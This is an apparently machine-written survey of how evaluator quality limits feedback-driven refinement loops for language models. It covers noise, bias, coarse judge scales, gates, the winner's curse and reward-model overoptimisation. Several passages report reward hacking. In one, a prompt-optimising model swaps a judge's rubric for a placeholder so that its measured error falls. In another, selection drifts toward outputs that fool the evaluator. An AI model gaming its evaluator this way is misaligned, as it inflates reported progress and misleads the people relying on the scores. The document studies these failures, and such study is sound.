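# How the quality of an evaluation metric limits feedback-driven refinement, and how poor feedback reinforces itself

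## The refinement loop and where the evaluator acts in it

A refinement loop is a procedure for improving a language model's output in rounds. A model writes a draft, an *evaluator* judges it and describes its faults in words, and a model rewrites the draft to remove them. Developers use these loops to refine translations, essays, computer programs, instructions for other models, and the data used to train and test those models. The evaluator may be a formula, a set of tests, a person or another language model, and all of these make mistakes. Because the model follows the evaluator's feedback when it rewrites, a mistaken evaluator can make the drafts worse without the decline showing in its own scores.

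Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) ran the loop on translations of parliamentary text in *Feedback as an Interface*. One German passage, on heart disease as a cause of death, contained the phrase "als alles andere zusammen" ("than all others combined"). The draft translation weakened this to "more than any other single factor" and garbled a later sentence about prevention. A language model that received only the German and the English gave the draft 75 out of 100. In a written comment, it identified both phrases and recommended revising them. The translating model then received the score and the comment and wrote a second version.

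The evaluator was right about both phrases. But across all seven models and six translation directions in the experiment, one round of refinement lowered mean quality from 83.46 to 82.13 out of 100, as measured by xCOMET, a model trained to score translations.

Step by step, the loop runs as follows.

1. A model drafts an output for the task.
2. The evaluator gives the draft a score, written *feedback* (what is wrong and what to change), or both.
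3. A stopping rule ends the loop if the score is high enough or the budget has run out.
4. The *reviser*, which may be the model that wrote the draft, rewrites it in response to the feedback.
5. A *gate* decides whether the revision replaces the previous version. Many loops have no gate and simply keep the newest text.
6. The loop returns to step 2. At any point the system may also store feedback or drafts for later use.

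### Self-Refine

The best-known early form of the loop is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). Most earlier systems trained a separate reviser for each task or relied on critiques from people. *Self-Refine* instead used one model, with three different prompts, to write the draft, the feedback and the revision. The feedback prompt contained worked examples whose critiques identified a particular phrase and proposed a specific change. For a program that summed the numbers from 1 to N by brute force, the feedback was to use the formula N(N+1)/2. The revision prompt included every earlier draft and critique so that the model could avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ran for at most four rounds.

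The method raised performance by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-3.5 solved 64.1% of a set of word problems both before and after refinement, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. GPT-3.5 reached 68.9% when an outside signal marked which answers were wrong.

Madaan and colleagues also examined a small sample of 35 cases, from mathematics and code optimisation, in which refinement failed. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6%. In a third of the successful cases, the reviser repaired the draft even though the feedback was partly wrong.

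Later models still had this difficulty. In *REFINEBENCH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 34 models revise their own answers to 1,000 problems over five turns with no outside feedback. The highest scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, met every item on the marking checklist for 29.5% of the problems at first and 31.3% at the end.

### Four jobs

An evaluator can serve four roles in a loop: scoring the draft, writing the feedback, deciding at the gate whether to keep a revision, and choosing what the system stores. One component often serves several of these roles. In *RubricRefine* (2026), a method for code that calls external tools, a single verifier scores each draft from 1 to 10 and writes pass-or-fail comments on each requirement. The score also determines when the loop ends and which draft is selected. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) instead splits a prompt-improving system into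 separate parts that diagnose failures, draft edits, grade the edits and apply them. This separation matters because the same mistake causes different harm in each role.

A wrong score affects the text only through the decisions that depend on it, such as the decision to stop. A score that is too high ends the loop with the fault still in place (a *false acceptance*), while one that is too low sends a sound draft back for changes it does not need.

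Wrong feedback goes straight into the next draft. It can omit a real fault (a *missed error*) or report one that does not exist (a *false alarm*). *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of a missed error. A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question. A *judge*, a language model in the evaluator's role, read this answer three times without the passages and found no error. When the judge also had the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

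Kumar and colleagues then let a system act on the advice of such an uninformed judge. On an instruction-following task, the share of constraints that the output met fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round lowered it. The same system reached 87% when it was told to revise but given no feedback. The judge was not shown the task, which is a harsher condition than in most real deployments, but hiding only the constraints was nearly as harmful.

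Feedback can also be correct but unhelpful. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of edits to code that draws figures, attributes some bad rounds to feedback the verifier had hallucinated. Others followed feedback that was correct but imprecise, or that gave no direction for a repair.

A gate can undo the damage of bad feedback if it does not share the error. Self-Refine usually returned the latest draft, but for inventing acronyms it kept the highest-scoring one, because quality rose and fell between drafts. Four successive drafts for one title scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a stricter gate for translating mathematics into a formal language that a computer can check. A candidate replaces the kept version if it passes every check or if the proof-checking program's verdict improves. If that verdict stays the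 same, the candidate must fix at least one fault that the judges had flagged and add no new ones. Wahi's system is also stricter. It applies an edit only if a set of mechanical checks and a judge both approve it, and keeps the edit only if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

An earlier prototype of Wahi's, meant to improve the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, had a weaker gate. The optimising model proposed replacing the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then returned prose with no ratings in it. The surrounding software recorded this as a 3 on every count, which was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been. Measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate promoted the prompt without the rubric. A wrong decision at the gate does more harm than a wrong score on a discarded draft, because every later round starts from the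 version the gate kept.

When a model stores an evaluator's feedback for reuse, a mistake in that feedback can affect later work that the evaluator never judged. In an ordinary loop, the critique disappears with the conversation. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) instead proposes that the model write the feedback into a memory and consult it before a new task, so that its first draft already follows the advice.

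### Kinds of evaluator

*Who can we trust?* (2026) sketches the field's history as a move from formulas that compare a text with a human-written one towards language models that give scores, rubric ratings or critiques. The main kinds in use are these:

- A text-overlap formula counts the word sequences that a draft shares with a text written by a person. BLEU, common in translation, and ROUGE, common in summarisation, work this way.
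- A learned metric is a model trained to predict the scores that people would give. COMET does this for translation.
- A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks what comes out.
- A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, which a person or a model marks one by one. *RubricHub* (2026) presents rubrics as a more reliable alternative to a single coarse score.
- A judge is a language model with instructions to assess a text, and it can write feedback as well as score.
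- A human rating comes from a person who follows written guidelines.

A formula produces a number and a test suite produces a list of failures, so a loop that uses either needs something else to turn the result into advice. Judges evaluate the output and give advice in one step, which helps explain their popularity. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on natural language generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. Judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

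Evaluators also differ in what they receive. A *reference-based* evaluator compares the draft with a known good answer, while a *reference-free* one works from the draft and usually the input. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a reference-free metric is in effect a second text generator, because it ranks possible outputs for a given input, and that it is biased towards what that generator would write. Their example is a German sentence about a man with "einen mächtigen Kater", a bad hangover. *Kater* also means "cat". The metric Prism-src, which scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, gave −1.6 to the human translation and a better score, −0.4, to one in which the man "has only one powerful cat". Deutsch and colleagues found this translation by searching for the output with the best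 score, which is roughly what a refinement loop does when it revises towards a score.

A reference can help a judge a great deal, depending on the task. In *RAVEL* (2026), a judge of complete pieces of writing agreed with human preferences 92% of the time. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56%, close to chance, without the reference. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on news summaries, where many different versions are acceptable. When they gave it the source article, a larger share of its complaints pointed at real faults, but also giving it a correct reference summary wiped out 82% of that gain.

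To check an evaluator, researchers usually collect human ratings of the same texts and measure how closely the two sets of scores correlate. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) objects that the available ratings are largely in English and that a metric which passes on one task may fail on another. It proposes damaging good texts by known amounts instead, and testing whether the metric's score falls as the damage increases. Other checks cover only part of the evaluator. Experts with doctorates approved 821 of 854 checklist items sampled by Lee and colleagues, which is evidence that the checklist is sound but not that the model applies it correctly. Some of the "human" scores used as the standard may also come from a model. Wahi's code-quality benchmark has human scores for 15 of its 54 software directories, and a model tuned to those 15 supplied the rest.

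Yang and colleagues found that only 16% of papers in 2025 compared a judge with people. In those papers, judges tracked overall quality but agreed poorly with people on narrow criteria such as fluency. This is a problem for refinement because feedback consists of narrow complaints about a single draft, and a judge that ranks systems correctly could still be wrong about where the fault in a sentence lies.

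### Noise, coarseness and bias

*Noise* is evaluator error that varies at random and averages to zero. A judge that gives the same essay 72, 78 and 75 on three readings is noisy, and the mean of many readings would settle near the right score. *Bias* is error that leans consistently in one direction. Prism-src, for example, will score the powerful cat higher however often it is run. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that extra samples reduce the random part of an error but can leave a shared, systematic part untouched. One form of bias that particularly concerns loops is *self-bias*, the amount by which a model overrates its own output compared with a trusted score.

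*Coarseness* means that the scale has too few levels to distinguish a better draft from a worse one. The second and fourth acronyms in the Self-Refine example, TACC-SIM and TACC-SIMF, both scored 17, so a gate that uses only the score has no basis for choosing between them. Kumar and colleagues connect the problem to a law from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, which says that a regulator with fewer different responses can correct fewer kinds of disturbance.

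Repeated scoring can average out evaluator errors that are purely random. But Wahi, after months of running these loops on contracts and code, reports that the search moved toward outputs whose scores were wrong. This is usually called *reward hacking*, a rise in the evaluator's score without a rise in the quality it stands for.

### How an error reinforces itself

An evaluator's error is *self-reinforcing* when its result feeds a later draft or judgment and makes the same error more likely there, or harder to detect. Repeating a mistake is not enough to make it self-reinforcing. Self-reinforcement can happen in the conversation, stored text, a model's weights, and the benchmark that reports the result.

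In Self-Refine, the reviser reads all the earlier critiques in the conversation, including false ones. Cai and colleagues describe a general pattern in which later steps build on a wrong early decision and tend to stay coherent with one another. In their schematic model, each step multiplies the existing error by some factor and adds a little new error. Old error shrinks if the factor is below one and can grow if it is above one. They offer the model as an analytical aid, not a measurement, though the round-by-round losses that Kumar and colleagues recorded are at least consistent with it.

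Text saved from one conversation becomes part of the instructions for the next task. This text may be a rewritten prompt, a saved memory or an agent's notes on its own failures, as in the 2023 method Reflexion. If it contains bad advice from the evaluator, the evaluator may well approve later work that follows that advice.

When a model is trained on critiques or verdicts, their errors enter its weights. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares two kinds of judge for a model that learns from critiques of its own output. A fixed judge is a frozen copy of the model. A moving judge is the current model, so every change to the model, for better or worse, also changes the judge. The paper hypothesizes that the moving judge will give less stable feedback.

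Errors are most awkward in the benchmark, because people use it to check whether the loop worked. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found self-bias in translation tests that the models had helped to write. Each model's test sentences were more similar to one another, even across unrelated topics, than to other models' sentences. Involving human experts does not fully prevent such errors. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) uses experts' critiques to revise responses for evaluation datasets. A cheaper variant gives the model only the experts' votes and leaves it to infer what made the winner better. The acknowledged risk is that the inferred "domain knowledge" is wrong.

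*WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for building question-answering tests, gives the critic and the generator separate prompts and, where possible, separate model calls to reduce self-reinforcing errors. It also uses a fixed program to decide pass or fail. Two calls to one model can still share that model's biases, so detecting them requires a *held-out check*, which is a trusted measure of quality that the loop neither receives nor optimises.

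## How noise, coarse scales and bias turn into bad advice

Two small models illustrate how much harm wrong feedback and wrong decisions at the gate can do. Both are the author's own and use invented numbers.

### A critic that does more harm as drafts improve

Take a draft with E errors and C correct passages. The critic, meaning whatever writes the feedback, notices an error at its *detection rate*, and the reviser fixes a noticed error at its *repair rate*. The critic also complains about correct passages, at its *false-alarm rate*, and the reviser spoils a passage that drew such a complaint at its *damage rate*. The expected number of repairs, less the number of passages spoiled, is

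net repair = E × (detection rate) × (repair rate) − C × (false-alarm rate) × (damage rate)

Suppose the critic catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct passages, while the reviser fixes 70% of the caught errors and spoils half of the wrongly flagged passages. For a draft with 2 errors and 18 correct passages, one round repairs 0.84 passages on average and spoils 0.90, a net loss of 0.06. For a better draft, with 1 error and 19 correct passages, it repairs 0.42 and spoils 0.95, a net loss of 0.53. A poor draft with 5 errors and 15 correct passages would have a net gain of 1.35. The critic's accuracy is the same in all three cases, but a better draft has fewer errors to catch and more correct passages to wrongly flag.

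Repairs and damage balance at about 2.1 errors in 20 passages. If the repair and damage rates stay the same from round to round, every draft moves towards that level, so drafts with more errors improve and those with fewer get worse. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives an upper limit on accuracy under repeated self-correction from two similar rates, the chance that a model keeps a right answer and the chance that it corrects a wrong one.

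*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses much the same accounting for models that reconsider their own answers. The change in accuracy equals the share of answers that were wrong times the rate at which they are corrected, minus the share that were right times the rate at which they are overturned. Two of the measured cases have the same correction rate, 35.0%. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B began with 17.4% of its answers right. Reconsidering overturned 19.1% of those, yet accuracy rose by 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B began with 89% right on yes-or-no reading questions, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points even though it overturned just 5.4% of its right answers.

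Those are different models on different tasks. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, offers a closer comparison because the same five models answered questions of every difficulty. Self-correction lowered their scores by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the cause was that the model had found a problem that did not exist. Models that over-edit strong translations show the same pattern.

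The formula treats the four rates as separate, but in practice a critic often catches more errors by raising more objections. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and the solver revised the rejected ones once. The reviewer was the solver's own model in one condition and a mid-sized model from a different developer in another. Tanveer's counts give the following values for the formula's four rates.

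| Reviewer | Detection | Repair | False alarms | Damage | Right answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 9 of 41 | 18 of 52 | 3 of 18 | 52 → 58 |
| Different developer's model | 27 of 48 | 12 of 27 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 1 | 52 → 64 |

The reviewer that missed more errors produced the larger gain, though the rise to 58 could be due to chance at this sample size. Self-review did little damage only because the solver ignored 15 of the 18 false alarms and kept its correct answers. It acted on the other three, and all three answers became wrong. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, the final score would have been 43, well below the 52 it reached without review. A bad critic can therefore do more harm when the reviser follows instructions more faithfully.

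### A gate with a noisy or biased evaluator

How well a gate can stop this damage depends on the size of the evaluator's errors compared with the real differences between drafts.

In the second model, the true change in quality from one revision follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The evaluator reads that change with an error of its own, also normal, with mean b (the bias) and standard deviation τ (the noise). The gate keeps the revision if the measured change is positive. Let m = μ + b be the average reading and s² = σ² + τ² its variance. Counting a rejected revision as no change, the expected true gain per round is

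μΦ(m/s) + (σ²/s)φ(m/s)

Here Φ(m/s) is the share of revisions that the gate keeps, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The Φ term is what the loop would gain by keeping that share at random. The φ term is the extra gain from telling good revisions from bad ones, and it shrinks as noise grows because s is in the denominator.

Let μ = −0.5 and σ = 1, so that the average revision makes the draft slightly worse but many improve it.

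| Evaluator | Revisions kept | True gain per round | Measured gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 31% | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Noise, τ = 3 | 44% | −0.09 | +1.03 |
| Same noise, average of nine readings | 36% | +0.08 | +0.35 |
| Bias, b = 2 | 93% | −0.34 | +1.53 |

With a perfect evaluator, the loop improves the draft even though most revisions are bad. With a noisy evaluator, the draft gets worse, while the loop's own records show steady progress. Averaging nine independent readings cuts the noise to a third and restores part of the gain. Averaging would not help the biased evaluator, which approves almost everything.

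The assumption that the average revision is harmful has some support. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse a nearly identical gate and test it on Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, and rewrites lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points.

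If the evaluator is unbiased and μ, σ and τ are known, the best rule for a single decision is to keep a revision only when its measured gain exceeds −μτ²/σ². For the noisy evaluator in the table, that threshold is 4.5. The rule would keep about 6% of revisions and gain about 0.01 per round, so it would prevent the loss but recover little of the improvement hidden by noise.

Stricter gates did not help Hu and Tang's loops over whole runs. A gate calibrated on earlier runs finished about 2 points below the simple keep-if-better rule, a difference that could be chance. A conventional significance test lost 7 to 12 points of the available gain on a question-sorting task. One possible reason is that these loops, like most in use, scored every version on the same test items. The current version has often been accepted partly because of a lucky score on those items, so a challenger has to beat an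 inflated score. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. Their data fit this explanation, but they did not isolate lock-in as the cause.

### Why selection inflates scores

Measured gain can differ from true gain even when the evaluator is unbiased. Suppose four drafts are equally good and the evaluator's scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points. The errors average zero over all four drafts, but the loop keeps the draft with the highest score, which will be about 3.1 points too high on average. With sixteen drafts, it will be about 5.3 points too high. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

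A gate selects in the same way, because a revision is more likely to pass when the error is in its favor. In the noisy example above, the revisions that the gate keeps have an average reading of +2.35 but an average true change of −0.22. The rejected revisions have errors averaging −2.0, which would offset the positive errors if they were counted. The loop discards these revisions, so its record of progress contains mostly errors that make revisions look better than they are.

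Hu and Tang measured the effect by also scoring the final instructions on 600 items that the loops never used. Fixed rules marked the answers, so the noise came from the small number of test items. When the gate used 16 items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the unused ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the score in loops with 16 items rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on the unused items ended 0.6 points below where it had started.

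Scoring the starting and current versions on 64 held-out items removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points reliably would take a few hundred items.

Judges also add noise. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave a rating other than their most common one about a quarter of the time. Their ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, so responses of different quality often received the same score.

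### Coarse scales and invented reasons

Suppose a judge can only give whole numbers and a draft's true quality is 3.1. One revision raises it to 3.4 and another lowers it to 2.8, but the judge gives all three versions a 3. A gate that requires a higher score rejects both revisions. A gate that accepts ties keeps both, so quality could slide from 3.4 to 2.6 over several rounds without any change in the score.

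Repeating the judgment helps only if the judge's score varies between readings. An average of 3s and 4s contains information that no single score does, but if the judge always gives 3, further readings add no information.

A score out of 100 distinguishes far fewer levels of quality than the scale allows. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 responses in several scoring formats. On the 100-point scale, they used at most 37 of the 101 available values and gave mostly multiples of five. Adjusted for how unevenly they used those values, the scale had 7 to 12 effective levels, compared with 3 or 4 for a five-point scale. When the judges could only accept or reject, two or more responses tied for the top score on 77% to 78% of prompts, so a system choosing the best one would have had to pick at random among them. With the 100-point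 scale, such ties occurred on 40% to 47% of prompts.

These ties can hide differences in quality that the judge is able to detect. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge gave only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. Choosing the top-scored response captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have achieved. The judge's scores had a respectable overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of it came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general. Among responses to a single prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

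Landesberg then showed GPT-5 two responses at a time and asked which was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61% on the same pairs. The pairs included some deliberately easy ones, which raise both percentages, and the benefit was less reliable with four responses to choose from. Still, GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not reflect.

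Finer scales and direct comparisons have problems too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. When judges compare responses directly, they can favour one position. Gondara and colleagues asked three judges to compare a response with itself. Two called a tie at least 95% of the time, but the third did so only 42% of the time and tended to favour the first copy. They also trained 66 models on data selected using the different formats and detected no difference in results between formats, although the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences. Coarseness probably matters less for filtering a large dataset, where many selections are good enough, than for a gate that compares two nearly identical drafts.

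Coarse scales also affect the written feedback. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, while identifying one faulty passage among twenty takes more than four bits. A score of 3 out of 5 could mean a wrong date, a weak ending or a clumsy style throughout. To explain such a verdict, a critic must find the details in the draft itself. If it finds no fault, it must still give a reason, and a language model can always produce a plausible one. This raises the false-alarm rate in the critic model above.

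*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) found judges doing something close to this. One model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and five small open judges had to decide which was better and explain why. The prompt allowed a tie, but the judges almost never declared one, so they were giving reasons for a difference in quality that did not exist. When the researchers added misleading labels about who had written each summary, the explanations changed even when the verdict did not. For one judge, Mistral-7B, about 43% of these explanations leaned towards the wording of the label.

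The remedy reverses the order of work. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the text, and then scores the summaries from those notes alone, without editing the notes. This way, the judges recognised 82% to 94% of the equal pairs as equal. Judges that reasoned criterion by criterion without fixing the evidence first were less dependable, and were the most easily swayed by padding in a summary. The tests covered only summaries and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and software rather than people assessed how the explanations had changed. Still, the order of work seems worth copying in a refinement loop, because the reviser acts on the explanation.

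### Pushing harder on an imperfect score

More rounds or more candidates give a loop more chances to find a real improvement, but also more chances to find outputs that the evaluator overrates.

The standard early measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied *reward models*, models that learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human ratings were expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people to provide the "gold" scores, and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then optimised answers against a proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it tends to write answers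 the proxy scores highly.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model would normally write. Its square, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets the early gain and β the later harm, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that have no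 separate reward model.

Ordinary noise does not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and the evaluator's error are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality, though quality rises by less than the score does. Even under extreme noise, selecting by score is then no worse than choosing at random. The noisy gate in the second model lost quality because its revisions were worse on average than the draft they replaced, so even accepting them at random was harmful. In best-of-n, all the candidates come from the same source, so choosing among them at random does not lower expected quality.

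A more likely cause of the fall is a bias that appears only in unusual outputs. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of its training examples, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Strong selection pushes outputs toward those excessive lengths, so checking the evaluator on ordinary drafts could miss the problem.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines when the peak must occur under best-of-n and similar methods. It ranks every possible output by proxy score and analyses how true quality changes along the ranking. Adding candidates shifts the choice towards the top. According to the paper's theorem, if quality rises with the score at the bottom of the ranking but falls with it at the top, selection helps at first and then does harm. If quality rises at both ends,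 more selection always helps, and if it falls at both ends, selection does harm from the start. If quality falls at the bottom and rises at the top, selection first does harm and then helps.

An invented example shows the usual pattern, in which choosing from more candidates helps at first and then hurts. Suppose outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the evaluator's scores are good, those below are bad, and the top tenth are bad outputs that fool the evaluator. A single candidate is good 40% of the time. The highest-scoring of three is good 60% of the time, the highest-scoring of ten 35%, and the highest-scoring of fifty less than 1%.

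Khalaf and colleagues' theorem is too general. It states that, for any bounded measure of true quality, the expected quality of the chosen output has at most one turning point as the number of candidates grows. But if the top-ranked 1% of outputs in the example are also good, the chance of choosing a good output is 41% with one candidate, 63% with three, 29% with 25 and 63% again with 100. A single peak is guaranteed if quality rises and then falls only once along the ranking. That may be common, but a developer cannot assume it.

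One proposed remedy, *HedgeTune*, looks for the number of candidates at which adding more stops helping. It can also tune a softer rule that usually picks high-scoring candidates but sometimes picks others. In a constructed test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of outputs, the tuned soft rule gained about 10% in true quality over ordinary best-of-n from around 50 candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead uses pessimistic selection, which treats high scores with caution, and proves that it can beat best-of-n in a simplified setting. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) extends the analysis to imperfect safety filters and finds that selection can amplify their mistakes too.

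HedgeTune needs true quality scores for a sample of outputs, at least once, to find where true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger and more expensive evaluator, but then that evaluator has to be trustworthy. They also trained small reward models on a larger one's preferences, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. When a proxy's scores consistently ran counter to true quality, the best setting was to ignore the proxy and keep the model's ordinary output.

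## What models do with feedback that is correct

A revision can fail because the feedback was wrong or because the reviser could not use correct feedback. Most experiments cannot separate these causes. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the second by using tasks that a simple program can check completely, so the feedback was always correct.

### Feedback with no errors in it

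The tasks came in three families of 480 cases each. The exact-length tasks required a text of a set length, from 10 to 500 words, that contained several specified words or phrases. The lexical tasks required certain words to appear, sometimes at set positions or at the ends of sentences. The compositional tasks fixed the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence. Every lexical and compositional case came with a human-written text that met all its requirements, so each could be solved.

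After each draft, the program listed every violation that remained. For the length tasks, the list gave the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times, and the loop stopped at the first draft that met every requirement. Because the same rules produced the feedback and decided success, the feedback could not miss an error or report a false one.

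Average success across the three families ranged from 17.4% to 99.8% for the 19 models in the experiment. The table shows success rates for eight of them, in percent.

| Model | Length, first draft | Length, after eight revisions | Lexical | Compositional | Average after eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
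| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

On the length tasks, even the best models began with poor drafts. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 5.2% on first drafts, 32.4% after one revision and 99.6% after eight. Luck over repeated attempts cannot explain this improvement. If each of the nine drafts had an independent 5.2% chance of passing, at least one would pass in 1 − (1 − 0.052)⁹, or 38%, of cases, and in fewer if some cases are harder than others. For Qwen3 14B, the same calculation gives at most 19%, and the model reached 15.6%, so the feedback may have helped it no more than starting over each time would have.

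Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher average than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters, and a slightly higher average than Llama 3.1 70B.

The gap in success between models came from how they revised, not from the quality of their first drafts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this by having different models revise the same drafts on 240 length tasks. Starting from GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM-4 9B itself 8.3%. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded 76.2% of the time, Gemma 2 9B 33.8% and Qwen3 14B 17.1%. Llama led by at least 42 points in all six comparisons.

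A further experiment tested single revisions by giving models a fixed text and asking them to add or remove 1 to 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, but in 21% of cases it ended further from the target than it began. Qwen3 8B left the word count unchanged half the time. The version of Llama without instruction training changed the length in the right direction only 31% of the time, which suggests that the ability to act on feedback depends heavily on training.

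### Why failed runs get stuck

Models repeated an earlier draft exactly in 85% of failed runs on length tasks, 79% on lexical tasks and 90% on compositional tasks. Depending on the task family, 49% to 71% of failed runs ended with three identical drafts in a row, even though the feedback had listed what was wrong each time.

Part of the reason could be that the smaller models always chose the most probable next word, which makes repetition more likely. But when Jiang, Liu and colleagues reran 60 cases with some randomness in word choice, the success rate barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and fell from 18% to 13% for Qwen3 14B.

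A model may also repeat itself because the conversation contains its failed drafts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took runs that had begun to repeat and deleted everything except the task, the current draft and the current feedback. Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, but its final success rate rose only from 10.8% to 21.7%. GLM-4 9B's rose from 3.3% to 8.3%. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely.

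More revisions helped little. Of 144 failed runs that continued to as many as 32 revisions, 12 eventually succeeded, and 10 of those were Llama's.

These tasks are narrow, and the checker could not detect a text that had the right number of words but was still bad. The closest everyday equivalent of its feedback is the output of a program's tests, which can also miss errors. But the experiment shows that small models can fail most of the time for reasons that no improvement in the evaluator would fix.

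### Feedback from someone who knows the answer

For most tasks, no program can list every fault. An evaluator that has the correct answer is the next best option. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the answers to nine sets of questions, with worked solutions where these existed. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote feedback on each wrong attempt, and software masked the final answer if the feedback revealed it. The solvers, two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models, had up to ten rounds.

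Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Detailed feedback led to much higher accuracy than only saying that the answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed feedback and about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the figures were 96.5% and about 86%.

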